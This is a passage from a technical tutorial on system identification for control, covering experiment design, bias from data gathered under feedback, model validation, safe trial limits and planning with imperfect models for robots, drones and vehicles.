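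Fitting only to the latest data can still work if something else preserves the information in the older data. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates a walking robot's physical parameters in two stages. The second stage fits only its own new data, but it starts the search from the first estimate and penalizes parameters that stray from a prior value. In their nonlinear algorithm, Wagenmaker and colleagues also fit only to the latest round. Each round is twice as long as the one before, so the latest holds about half the data from all rounds, and they lose little by leaving out the rest.

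**If the machine drifts, old data no longer describe it accurately.** For example, the *NanoBench* recordings include hover flights of about two minutes in which a drone's battery drops from about 4.2 to 3.1 volts and the rotors lose thrust. The best remedy is to measure the cause of the drift and add it to the state, as the helicopter group did with rotor speed. Once voltage is an input to the model, the engineer can pool all the flights again.

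When nobody can measure the cause, the usual approach is to forget old data gradually. A forgetting factor $\lambda$ slightly below 1 multiplies the weight of all older data at every step. With $\lambda = 0.99$, data recorded 100 steps ago have 37% of their original weight. Some methods adjust $\lambda$ during operation. In an example from *Fast RLS Identification Leveraging the Linearized System Sparsity* (2025), a quadrotor's mass changes abruptly after ten seconds, and $\lambda$ drops to about 0.45. Five steps at that value would reduce the weight of everything older to 2%. Such a low $\lambda$ lets the estimate adapt quickly, but it is dangerous when the machine is barely moving, because the new data then don't replace the information being discarded.

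Drift in the machine and an inexact model can both make the fitted parameters change from one trial to the next. Rerunning an old controller from the same starting point helps to tell them apart. If the machine now behaves differently, it has changed; otherwise, the model probably has the wrong form.

### Finding where the model is weak

The most common check is the one-step error, the difference between the recorded next state and the model's prediction from the current one. It is easy to compute, but small one-step errors can add up to a large error over many steps. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, while the model predicts that it stays constant. The one-step error is never more than 0.01, but after 100 steps the real value is 0.37 and the simulated value is still 1.

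A multi-step check starts the simulation from a recorded state, feeds in the recorded actions, and compares the whole simulated path with the recorded one. This is closer to how the design step uses the model. Longer simulations aren't always better, though, because on an unstable machine small errors grow so quickly that even a good model soon drifts from the recorded path. Sobanbabu and colleagues fitted their robot's parameters using simulations of different lengths, from 0.05 to 2 seconds, and tested the resulting controllers on a forward jump. Short simulations missed slow effects, and long ones became unstable. Drawing the length at random from the whole range worked better than any fixed length.

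To find where the fault is, the engineer can restart the simulation every half second or so along the failed trial and plot the error of each segment. The earliest segment with a large error is usually the best place to start, since later errors may come from states that the controller reached only because something had already gone wrong.

A low error on the recorded data doesn't prove the parameters are right. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2024) defines prediction error with respect to a particular policy, because the error depends on the distribution of states that policy visits.

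Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, show how two parameters can hide each other's errors. In their example, a force $u$ pushes an object with strength $\theta$, and damping $\phi$ resists its speed $v$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta u_t - \phi v_t + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose the speed is always twice the force during the trial. Raising $\phi$ by 0.1 and $\theta$ by 0.2 then leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't rule out the wrong pair. Shin and colleagues fitted this model separately to a trial with a sustained push and to one that alternated between strong and weak pushes. Both fits matched their own data almost down to the noise. But the sustained push gave wrong parameters and much larger errors on a new trial, while the alternating push gave nearly correct parameters. The engineer should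 therefore keep back some trials for checking, with different kinds of motion from those used for fitting.

The engineer can also look for regions where the model is weak before running the next trial. To do this, the engineer fits several models, each to a different random sample of the data, and simulates the planned controller in all of them. Where the predictions disagree, the data are not enough to determine what will happen. In the left-right example, one model might predict a reward of 1 for going right and then left, and another might predict 0. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are correct, because models with the same structural error can all make the same mistake.

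### Experiments aimed at the task

In the standard loop, the engineer waits for the next controller to visit the weak regions. The alternative is to design an experiment that goes there. Designs of this kind usually start from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a trial says about the parameters:

$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t J_t^\top J_t,$$

where $J_t$ contains the change in the predicted next state for a small change in each parameter, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The inverse of $F$ sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. *ASID* (2024), a method for robot manipulation, uses this limit as the basis for its exploration. A common criterion is to choose the inputs that minimize $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$, the sum of these limits over all parameters.

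This criterion ignores the task. An error in one parameter may ruin the controller, while the same error in another makes no difference. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, add the missing weights. If the engineer designs a controller from slightly wrong parameters, the extra cost on the real system is approximately quadratic in the parameter error. The matrix $H$ of this quadratic, which they call the model-task Hessian, says how much each error costs. Their criterion is to minimize

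$$\mathrm{tr}(H\,\Gamma^{-1}),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the average over the trial of the products of states and actions, and plays the part of $F$ for a linear system. The expected extra cost is roughly this number times the noise variance, divided by the length of the experiment.

For example, suppose an experiment can divide one unit of excitation between two parameters that don't interfere, and errors in the first count 100 times as much. An equal split gives a total weighted error of $100/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 202$. The best split puts ten elevenths on the first parameter and gives $110 + 11 = 121$, which is 40% lower.

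The difficulty is that $H$ depends on the true system, which nobody knows yet. Their algorithm, TOPLE, handles this by alternating:

1. Run the system with random inputs and fit a model.
2. Compute $H$ as if the fitted model were true.
3. Find the inputs that minimize the criterion, within a limit on average input power.
4. Run them for twice as long as the previous round, refit, and return to step 2.

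Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for stable linear systems and long enough experiments, no method can beat TOPLE by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In one of their examples, the state has $n$ dimensions and errors in one direction are especially harmful. Learning all parameters equally well gives an extra loss about $n$ times TOPLE's, and exciting the system with the best random noise gives one about $n^2$ times TOPLE's.

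The same paper shows a drawback of relying on good controllers for data. If a learner tries to keep its running costs as low as possible while it learns, the extra cost of its final controller after $T$ steps shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$, while a dedicated experiment achieves $1/T$. Ignoring constants, that is 1/100 compared with 1/10,000 after 10,000 steps. The rates differ because a good controller holds the state close to its target, where there is little left to learn. Abbeel and Ng's loop probably has some of this disadvantage because it gives up exploration, although it only aims to match the teacher.

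For nonlinear systems, the experimenter also has to plan how to reach the informative states. In the example with ten bumps, a method that tries to learn every parameter reaches all ten but spends most of its time on the nine that don't matter. The task-weighted method concentrates on the tenth and finds a nearly optimal controller. In a simulation of a simplified drone, it came within 10 cost units of the optimum in fewer than 20 episodes of 50 steps, while random inputs and uniform learning each took more than 40 episodes.

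Lee and colleagues extend the theory to models that are nonlinear in their parameters. Their bound on the extra control cost is the difficulty of control times the difficulty of identification, divided by the number of exploration rounds. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) suggests using an inaccurate simulator to reach the informative states, by transferring policies that explore well in simulation instead of the policy that solves the task there. A simulator that is too crude for the task may still be good enough for learning to explore.

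The work by Sobanbabu and colleagues is a test on a real machine. They strapped 4.7 kg, about a third of the robot's own weight, to a four-legged Unitree Go2. In the first stage they recorded hand-chosen motions and estimated the robot's mass properties and motor behaviour. In the second they searched in simulation for the sequence of commands that minimized $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$, ran it on the robot, and refitted. They then trained controllers on each model and measured their errors on the real robot, relative to a controller trained on the standard model:

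| Task | After hand-chosen motions | After targeted motions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump with a turn | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following a velocity | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following a body tilt | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The hand-chosen motions hardly helped with body tilt, probably because they did little to excite the parameters that govern it. On the forward jump, a second stage with targeted commands gave an error of 3.6 cm, smaller than with random commands, so more data alone doesn't explain the second stage's gains.

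Shin and colleagues argue that this criterion, $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$, can favour energetic motion even when the effects of different parameters remain hard to separate. They instead look for a part of the trial in which each parameter has an effect that the others can't reproduce. On a simulated Go2 with 50 unknown parameters, their criterion reduced the average parameter error from 10.3% to 7.3% and the retrained controller's fall rate from 1.8% to 0.7%. On a simulated quadrotor, an older criterion did better than theirs.

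They also tested their method on a real Booster K1 humanoid, where it reduced the prediction error on new trials by 14.4%. Ordinary walking commands, with no experiment design, reduced it by 11.9%, and commands designed with $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1})$ reduced it by 10.0%. Shin and colleagues add that the improvement in control was limited. So the benefit of designing an experiment can be small, and a design based on a poorly chosen criterion can give worse results than ordinary commands.

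Some of the later methods learn only part of the model. *Learning What Matters* (2026) targets a set of critical parameters and corrects for the influence of the others, which makes sense when the engineer knows which parameters are critical. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers a machine that has changed before its next task is known, so the few available trials must serve a range of possible tasks. For cases where computing power is limited, *FLEX* (Blanke and Lelarge, 2023) chooses each input to maximize the information from the next step alone.

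All these criteria reduce errors from noise and too little data, but none corrects a structural error such as the missing dry friction.

### Keeping the trial safe

A targeted experiment tends to push the machine harder than normal operation does, and a new controller may have faults that simulation has not revealed. One protection is to keep using a proven controller. Sobanbabu and colleagues note that training a policy directly to maximize information can make a legged robot behave erratically, so they keep a pretrained walking policy and choose only the commands it receives, such as speed and gait. Shin and colleagues do the same. This limits the experiment to motions the policy can perform, but the policy has learned to perform them without falling.

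When the trial has to test a new controller, the engineer should set abort limits beforehand and have a fallback ready to take over, such as the previous controller or a human pilot. The limits must leave enough room for recovery. Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 5 m/s, and the fallback takes 0.2 seconds to act and can then brake at 5 m/s². The vehicle travels 1 m before braking and 2.5 m while braking, so the limit must be at least 3.5 m from the wall. Testing the fallback from states near the limits is also worthwhile, since it may never have operated there.

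Changing the controller in small steps also helps. For the car whose steering is four times as strong as the model says, the new design, $u = -0.618x$, makes the car diverge. If the old controller is $u = -0.2x$, a controller a quarter of the way from it to the new design is $u = -0.305x$. At each step, this controller moves the car to the other side of the path, at 22% of its previous distance. The trial is safe, and its data show the steering error as well as data from a failure would. With several states and controls, small steps are less reliable because a mixture of two stable linear controllers can be unstable, so the abort limits are still needed.

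The refit should include data from aborted trials, because the last moments before the limit often show where the model went wrong. But since trials stop at the limit, they provide no data from beyond it, and the model's predictions there remain guesses. The design step should therefore heavily penalize crossing the limit.

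## Fitting a model to data gathered under feedback

For a system with finitely many states, the engineer fits the model by counting. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of recorded steps with action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those steps that led to state $s'$, the estimated transition probability is

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

If steering left in a given state moved a car left in 45 of 50 recorded steps, the estimated probability of that outcome is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.04. Each pair of state and action has its own estimate, so it doesn't matter why the controller chose the action, provided the state is complete. A pair that never occurs in the data has no estimate.

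For linear dynamics, the usual method is regularized least squares. Let $z_t$ be the state and action stacked into one vector, and let $\Theta = [A\;B]$. The engineer chooses

$$\hat\Theta = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_t \lVert x_{t+1} - \Theta z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2,$$

which has the solution

$$\hat\Theta = \Big(\sum_t x_{t+1} z_t^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_t z_t z_t^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

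The small positive number $\lambda$ guarantees that the inverse exists. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) use this formula in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, but search only among models that agree with what the engineer already knows, such as an entry of $B$.

Feedback can bias the estimates in a linear fit, and it can leave some parameters undetermined no matter how long the recording is.

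### Feedback ties the input to past noise

Least squares works if the noise in each step is unrelated to the state and action just before it. This condition holds even under feedback when the engineer measures the full state and each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, because a controller can only react to disturbances that have already happened. The condition fails when a disturbance lasts longer than one step, because the controller reacts to the first part while the rest is still acting on the system.

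Suppose the output is $y_t = u_{t-1} + v_t$, so the true effect of the input is 1. Each disturbance lasts two steps, $v_t = e_t + e_{t-1}$, where the $e_t$ are independent with variance 1. The controller is $u_t = -0.5y_t + r_t$, where $r_t$ is an independent reference signal, also with variance 1. The covariance between $u_{t-1}$ and $v_t$ is then $-0.5$, and the variance of the input is 1.67. Regressing the output on the previous input gives

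$$1 - \frac{0.5}{1.67} = 0.7,$$

and more data don't help. Without the reference signal the regression gives $-0.5$, which has the wrong sign. The same thing can happen to a helicopter in a gust. The controller pushes right while the air pushes left, and the regression concludes that the control is weak.

Some other standard methods are more vulnerable. Spectral analysis, which estimates the system's response at each frequency, can fail even when each disturbance lasts one step. If the controller is a constant gain, $u = r - Fy$, then the formula in DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024) says that the estimate tends to

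$$\frac{G_0\,\phi_r - F\phi_v}{\phi_r + F^2\phi_v},$$

where $G_0$ is the true response and $\phi_r$ and $\phi_v$ are the strengths of the reference and the noise at that frequency. With no reference signal, this is $-1/F$. The engineer has identified the controller, upside down, and learned nothing about the machine. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, gave this as an example of why people had come to distrust closed-loop data. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, adds correlation analysis, standard subspace methods and output-error models to the list of methods that feedback biases. An output-error model treats all noise as fresh measurement error.

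There are several remedies:

| Method | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with a noise model | Fit the system and the pattern of the noise together, ignoring the feedback | A noise model flexible enough to be right |
| Instrumental variable | Use only the part of the input that varies with a known added signal | A recorded signal unrelated to the noise |
| Indirect | Fit the whole loop from reference to output, then solve for the system | An exactly known controller, without unmodelled saturation |
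| Two-stage | Predict the input from the reference, then fit the output to the predicted input | A recorded reference signal |

In the example above, the instrumental-variable estimate is the covariance of $r_{t-1}$ with $y_t$ divided by its covariance with $u_{t-1}$. Both covariances are 1, so the estimate is 1, which is correct. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses injected excitation in this way.

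The direct method is usually the most accurate if its noise model is right. Enqvist gives a formula for its bias $B$ at each frequency when it isn't:

$$|B|^2 = \frac{\lambda_0}{\Phi_u}\cdot\frac{\Phi_u^e}{\Phi_u}\cdot|H_0 - H|^2.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the underlying noise, $\Phi_u$ is the strength of the input, $\Phi_u^e$ is the part of the input that comes from noise fed back through the controller, and $H_0 - H$ is the error in the noise model. The bias is small if any one of the three factors is small enough. An engineer who can't model the noise well can therefore still get a good fit by adding a strong reference signal. In Enqvist's demonstration with 10,000 samples, an output-error model with the right order for the system was biased, while a model that also had the right noise structure was accurate. A crude model with about 150 coefficients was also fairly accurate,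 and became more accurate when he reduced it to first order.

*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that fitting a neural network directly is inconsistent when measurement noise enters both the recorded output and, through the controller, the input. Fitting the loop from the reference signal reduces this bias, but according to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), it removes the bias completely only for linear systems. A good state measurement helps more here than a better estimator. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proves that plain least squares works under a stabilizing controller with independent input noise when the state is measured, the noise is independent at each step, and the model is a weighted sum of known smooth functions. The error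 then shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of steps $T$.

### What a single gain hides

Even with perfect measurements and fresh noise, data from one fixed linear controller may not determine the model. Take the car's sideways distance from its path, now with noise of variance 1:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost} = x^2 + u^2.$$

In the model $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + w_t$, the true values are $a = b = 1$. The best policy is $u = -0.618x$, with an average cost of 1.618 per step.

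Suppose all the data come from the weaker policy $u = -0.2x$. The recorded distances then follow $x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + w_t$, and every model with

$$a - 0.2b = 0.8$$

predicts them equally well. One of these models is $a = 0.8173$, $b = 0.0865$. In this model steering is nearly twelve times weaker than in reality, so steering harder isn't worth the effort, and the best gain is exactly 0.2.

The standard design formula confirms this. With gain 0.2, both the model and the real car have an average cost of $p = 1.04/(1-0.64) = 2.889$. A gain $k$ is optimal in the model only if $k = bp(a - bk)$. With $k = 0.2$ and $a - 0.2b = 0.8$, this becomes $0.2 = 0.8bp$, so $b = 0.0865$.

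An engineer who fits this model and redesigns the controller will get 0.2 again. The measured cost will match the predicted 2.889, so nothing will look wrong, even though the cost is 79% above the optimum. More trials with the same controller only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

Other models on the same line are less dangerous because they lead to a visible failure. With a very small $\lambda$, regularized least squares picks the point on the line closest to zero, which is $a = 0.769$, $b = -0.154$. In this model, steering moves the car in the wrong direction. Its best policy is $u = +0.256x$, which makes the real car's distance grow by about 26% per step. The trial fails, but the data now contain two controller gains, and the next fit recovers $a = b = 1$. When a controller performs exactly as badly as its model predicts, however, nothing prompts the refitting loop to correct the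 model.

The gain 0.2 isn't special. For every gain $k$ between 0 and 1, the model with

$$b = \frac{k^2(2-k)}{(1+k^2)(1-k)}, \qquad a = 1 - k + kb$$

fits the data from $u = -kx$ perfectly and has $k$ as its best gain. At $k = 0.4$, for example, $a = 0.747$ and $b = 0.368$. Only $k = 0.618$ gives the true model. Polderman, in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control*, proved the general version. If the true matrix $A$ is invertible, only the true system both matches the closed-loop data and has the truly optimal gain. One might have hoped that finding the right controller would be easier than finding the right model, but in this setting the loop can't do one without the other.

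*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) recounts a 1980s result that adaptive controllers can converge to false parameter values with positive probability, so this risk is not limited to artificially chosen models.

There are several ways out:

- **Use a second gain.** Under $u = -0.5x$, the real distance shrinks to 50% of its previous value at each step, apart from noise, while the false model predicts 77%. The two equations $a - 0.2b = 0.8$ and $a - 0.5b = 0.5$ have the single solution $a = b = 1$.
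- **Add noise to the input.** With $u = -0.2x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise of variance $s^2$, the next state also shows the effect of $\eta$, which depends only on $b$. After $N$ steps, the standard error of $b$ is about $1/(s\sqrt N)$.
- **Use prior knowledge.** If the engineer knows $b$ from the steering geometry, one gain is enough to find $a$. Knowing the controller's gain doesn't help, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out, because the recorded states and actions already show it.
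- **Use a richer controller.** If the action also depends on the previous state, it is no longer a fixed multiple of the current one, and regression can separate $a$ from $b$.

In this example, the added noise raises the average cost by $3.89s^2$ per step. With $s = 0.5$, the engineer needs 400 steps to estimate $b$ to within a standard error of 0.1, at a total extra cost of about 389. With $s = 0.2$, the same precision takes 2,500 steps and the total extra cost is the same. Weaker noise therefore doesn't reduce the total extra cost, but it puts less strain on the machine.

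Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, prove that a sufficiently complex controller can make the data informative with no external excitation, just from the noise circulating in the loop. A plant that already has such a controller doesn't need a new one. They show that a system with several inputs doesn't need a varying reference signal on every input, contrary to what many in the field had believed. Adding a reference signal does shorten the experiment.

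### When the hidden parameters don't matter

The trap depends on the cost as well as on the data. Suppose the cost is just $x^2$, with no penalty on steering. The best policy in any model is then $u = -(a/b)x$, which cancels the whole predicted distance in one step. A model in which 0.2 is the best gain would therefore predict that the distance vanishes in one step, apart from noise. The recordings rule that model out, because the distance shrinks by only 20%. Under the truly optimal gain of 1, the data still don't determine $a$ and $b$ separately, but they do show that $a = b$, which is enough to find the best gain because it depends only on the ratio $a/b$.

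Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, generalizes this: the hidden parameters are harmless if the optimal gain stays the same under every small model change that leaves the closed loop unchanged under the optimal controller. Liu shows that when every input is penalized and $A$ is invertible, this condition holds only if no such change exists. Vignola and colleagues show that when no input is penalized, it is enough to know which directions of the state the inputs can push, without knowing how strongly.

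Under these results, a short warm-up with input noise is enough where the condition holds, and the engineer can then run each new certainty-equivalent controller without adding more noise. In Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, the length of the warm-up grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps. The warm-up has to start from a controller known to stabilize the system, and the algorithm returns to that controller permanently if the state or the new gain becomes too large. Where the condition fails, as in the car example with a penalty on steering, the engineer should keep varying the gain or adding noise. The theory of regret covers how much this worsens performance over time.

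### Why closed-loop data suit the next design

Despite these two problems, closed-loop data are sometimes the only option, because the machine is unstable without its controller or because production can't stop for an open-loop experiment. Closed-loop data can also have the advantage of weighting the model's errors by how much they matter for control.

Gevers derives this from a simple identity. Write the true system as $G_0$ and the model as $\hat G$. For linear systems these are transfer functions, which turn a history of inputs into an output and which multiply and add like ordinary numbers. The controller $C$ acts on the gap between the reference $r$ and the output $y$:

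$$u = C(r - y), \qquad y = G_0 u + v.$$

In the simulated loop, the output $\hat y$ satisfies $\hat y = \hat G C(r - \hat y)$. Solving for it gives

$$\hat y = S\hat G C r, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + \hat G C}.$$

Now take the model's error on the real data, $y - \hat G u$, and multiply it by $S$:

$$S(y - \hat G u) = S\big(y - \hat G C(r - y)\big) = S\big((1 + \hat G C)y - \hat G C r\big) = y - \hat y.$$

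The right-hand side is the control error, the difference between the behavior of the real loop and that of the designed loop. The left-hand side is the prediction error passed through the filter $S$. So a model with a small filtered prediction error also gives a small control error.

The filter gives little weight to harmless errors, usually those at low frequencies, where feedback is strong. At a frequency where $\hat G C = 9$, for example, $S$ is 0.1, so a squared prediction error counts for only a hundredth of its size. Around the crossover frequency, $S$ is much larger, and errors count at nearly full size or more.

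Gevers gives an extreme example in *Identification for Control*. The true system is $1/(s+1)$, whose output settles at 1 after a unit step in the input, while the model is $1/s$, whose output grows forever. With a proportional controller of gain 100, however, the closed loops are $100/(s+101)$ and $100/(s+100)$, which are almost the same.

Models with similar open-loop responses can also behave differently under feedback. Gevers, in *Modelling, Identification and Control*, compares $1/(s+1)$ with $1/\big((s+1)(0.1s+1)\big)$, whose open-loop step responses are similar. With a feedback gain of 100, the first closed loop settles smoothly, while the second overshoots by about 58%.

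The same chapter reports that engineers got excellent control with a 16th-order model of the two tracking loops in a compact-disc player. They fitted it to 2,000 closed-loop samples with the control task in mind. A detailed model of the loops would have an order of about 150.

The identity doesn't give the best model directly, because $C$ depends on the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the quantity to minimize is really

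$$S(\theta)\,[\,y(\theta) - G(\theta)\,u(\theta)\,].$$

Changing $\theta$ changes the controller, and a different controller would have produced different data, which nobody has recorded. The practical solution is to hold the data and the filter fixed at their previous values:

$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \Big(S(\hat\theta_{i-1})\,[\,y_t(\hat\theta_{i-1}) - G(\theta)\,u_t(\hat\theta_{i-1})\,]\Big)^2.$$

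Repeating this with data from each new controller gives the refitting loop, which doesn't in general reach the best controller. The identity compares the real and simulated loops under the same controller, which also explains why the process engineers' scheme used only the latest data.

### The 1996 result

Gevers's identity is about models that are too simple. In *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) instead assume that the model class contains the true system and that the only errors come from noise in a limited recording. They ask how to gather $N$ samples so that the controller computed from the fitted model performs as much like the ideal controller as possible.

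Their answer is to gather them in closed loop, under a particular controller. As mentioned earlier, this is the ideal controller for two common criteria: minimum-variance control, which makes the output vary as little as possible, and model-reference control, which makes the closed loop match a chosen target. When the ideal controller is running, the variance of the error in the designed controller at each frequency is approximately

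$$\frac{n}{N}|H|^2|F_H|^2,$$

where $n$ is the model order, $H$ describes the noise, and $F_H$ measures how sensitive the controller is to errors in the noise model. Open-loop data add a second term,

$$\frac{n}{N}|H|^2|F_G|^2\frac{\sigma^2}{\Phi_u},$$

where $F_G$ is the sensitivity to errors in the system model and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This term disappears only if the input is infinitely strong.

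The proof requires more than an exact model class. The engineer must use the direct method and estimate the noise model as well as the system. The excitation must be sufficient to identify the model. The controller at each frequency must depend smoothly on the model at that frequency, which is not true in general for LQG control (the version of LQR for noisy, partial measurements). The variance formula is an approximation for high-order models.

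The feasible substitute that Hjalmarsson and colleagues propose has two stages:

1. Record a fraction of the $N$ samples in open loop, fit a model, and compute a controller from it.
2. Run that controller for the remaining samples, refit, and compute the final controller.

Collecting data in two stages, the first in open loop and the second under feedback, provably beats collecting all $N$ samples in open loop, given enough data and a large enough share of it in the second stage. This holds even if the reference signal in the second stage is weaker than the input in the first.

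They tested the idea on a simulated second-order system with 1,000 samples per experiment. The loss is the average squared difference between the outputs of the ideal loop and the achieved one:

| Variance of the added signal | Loss, ideal controller running | Loss, open loop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0199 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.0029 | 0.214 | 74 |

The two-stage design did almost as well as the ideal for most ways of dividing the samples. The ratios overstate the benefit of closed-loop identification, however, because feedback also made the input vary more, by a factor of about 9 in the first case and 54 in the second. With equal input variance, the improvement was still more than 50%. When the open-loop stage was too short, the first model was sometimes so poor that its controller made the system unstable, and the reported averages exclude those runs.

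A later simulation by Gevers avoids part of this problem by giving the open-loop and closed-loop experiments the same output variance. The task was to find the highest feedback gain that is safe for every model within the 95% confidence region. The true limit was 2.2. Over 100 runs, the average limit was 1.36 with open-loop data and 2.04 with closed-loop data, so the closed-loop experiment allowed a much less conservative controller.

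Wagenmaker and colleagues found that learning is slow on data from good controllers. The apparent conflict with that finding comes mostly from a difference in cost functions. Minimum-variance control doesn't penalize the input, so the design doesn't need the parameters that can't be identified from data gathered under the ideal controller, as in the car example with unpenalized steering. When the input is penalized, the design can need such parameters. The 1996 result is therefore good support for gathering data in closed loop, but it doesn't justify running one LQR controller without added variation.

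### Checks for a bad fit

Before fitting, the engineer can regress the recorded actions on the recorded states. If the states explain nearly all of the variation in the actions, the data can't separate the effects of the two. The engineer can also refit with a different $\lambda$. If the parameters change a lot while the prediction errors hardly change, the data don't determine those parameters.

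Bias from lasting disturbances shows up instead as a correlation between the reference signal and the residuals, which are the differences between the recorded and predicted outputs. In the earlier example with the estimate of 0.7, this correlation is about 0.22. With 1,000 samples, chance would usually produce a correlation of only about 0.03, so the bias is easy to detect. Residuals that are correlated with their own past values point to a missing or wrong noise model.

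The engineer should also simulate the model together with the controller that gathered the data. That controller stabilized the real machine, so a model that it fails to stabilize is a bad basis for the next design. Direct fitting can produce such a model, as *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* warns. After the next trial, the engineer can compare the closed loop's actual behavior with the designed behavior.

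The false model in the car example passes the last two tests because the simulated and real loops are identical at a gain of 0.2. A brief trial at another gain shows that the model is wrong. Analyzing the old recordings can't fully replace such a trial. Gustavsson and colleagues show that, under a fixed noise-free linear controller, a more complicated system can produce exactly the same closed-loop data as the fitted one, so the engineer can't in general confirm afterwards that the data were sufficient.

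## Designing a controller from a model known to be wrong

Even a careful fit leaves errors in the model, and the design step tends to magnify them. A planner, meaning any procedure that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, compares many plans and often selects one whose cost the model underestimates.

Searching over more options can give a worse result even when the model is no less accurate. Suppose a robot takes the route with the lowest predicted cost. A familiar route has a true cost of 9, which the model predicts exactly. Each unfamiliar route has a true cost of 12, and the model's predictions for these routes are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2. If there is one unfamiliar route, its predicted cost is below 9 only 7% of the time. With ten, at least one prediction is below 9 about half the time, and with a hundred this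 is almost certain. The lowest of the hundred predictions is about 7, so the robot chooses that route and incurs a cost of 12 instead of 9.

Atkeson's *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes this mechanism and a second one. Some planners use the model's derivatives, which measure how much the predicted next state changes with the action, and derivatives amplify noise. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100u)$ changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 1. If the true slope is 1, the planner may calculate that an action has no effect, or twice its real effect.

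### Letting the plan disagree with the model

Atkeson ran into these problems with the robot arm that had to swing up a pendulum. This version used a nonparametric model, which predicts from nearby data, instead of the pendulum formula. It first planned with differential dynamic programming (DDP), which simulates the current policy forwards through the model and then works backwards along the simulated path to improve the policy. DDP worked well with a fitted formula but not at all with the nonparametric model. It needed an initial path consistent with the model, which was hard to find. The forward simulation often diverged, and the backward pass used inaccurate derivatives.

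Atkeson's remedy was to choose the states and the actions separately, and to replace the requirement that they obey the model with a penalty:

$$C_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \Big[\,C(x_k,u_k) + \lambda\,\lVert x_{k+1} - f(x_k,u_k)\rVert^2\Big].$$

$f$ is the learned model and $C$ is the task's cost function, which here is the squared distance from the human's demonstration plus the squared acceleration of the hand. $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize disagreement with the model.

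With $\lambda = 0$, learning failed because the model could not affect the plan. The optimal plan then combines the demonstrated states with zero hand acceleration. This plan has zero cost, but it is useless because nothing connects its states to its actions. Planning also failed when $\lambda$ was very high, since the plan then had to follow the model's errors too. For $\lambda$ between 100 and 100,000, the exact value made little difference.

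This range is probably so wide because the plan can spread a disagreement over many steps. A two-second swing at 60 steps per second has 120 steps. Correcting the model by a total of 0.1, split equally across the steps, adds $\lambda \times 0.1^2/120$ to the cost, which is about 0.008 at the bottom of the range and 8 at the top. A path that stays 0.3 radians away from the demonstration for the whole swing has a cost of about 11, so small corrections can be worthwhile even at the top of the range.

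On the first trial the robot copied the human's hand motion, and the pendulum did not get halfway up. The first planned motion brought it a little higher. After Atkeson added the new data and planned again, the third trial succeeded, and the robot could repeat it reliably. A separately learned controller balanced the pendulum at the end.

The demonstration probably contributed a lot to this success. Wherever the plan departs from the model, the cost pulls it towards a motion that a person has performed. If the cost only rewarded reaching the top, the planner could depart from the model by producing a plan in which the pendulum jumps there. The method produces only a path and a list of actions, with no feedback policy to correct deviations.

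Atkeson considered smoothing the model more heavily instead, but this gives up much of the benefit of a nonparametric model. Another suggestion was to raise $\lambda$ as data accumulate, or to vary it with the model's confidence at each point.

### What the helicopter designers changed

Abbeel and colleagues also used DDP, and at first it failed to converge for the flips and rolls because the target trajectory was too far from anything the helicopter could fly. They started with an artificial model in which the next state was 0.999 times the target state plus 0.001 times the real model's prediction, and gradually reduced the weight on the target state to zero. This helped the planner converge but gave no protection against model error, because the final helicopter plan follows the real model exactly, whereas Atkeson's final plan may still deviate from its model.

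That protection came from changes to the cost function, such as the penalty on abrupt control changes. Without that penalty, the controllers tended to switch the controls rapidly between low and high values.

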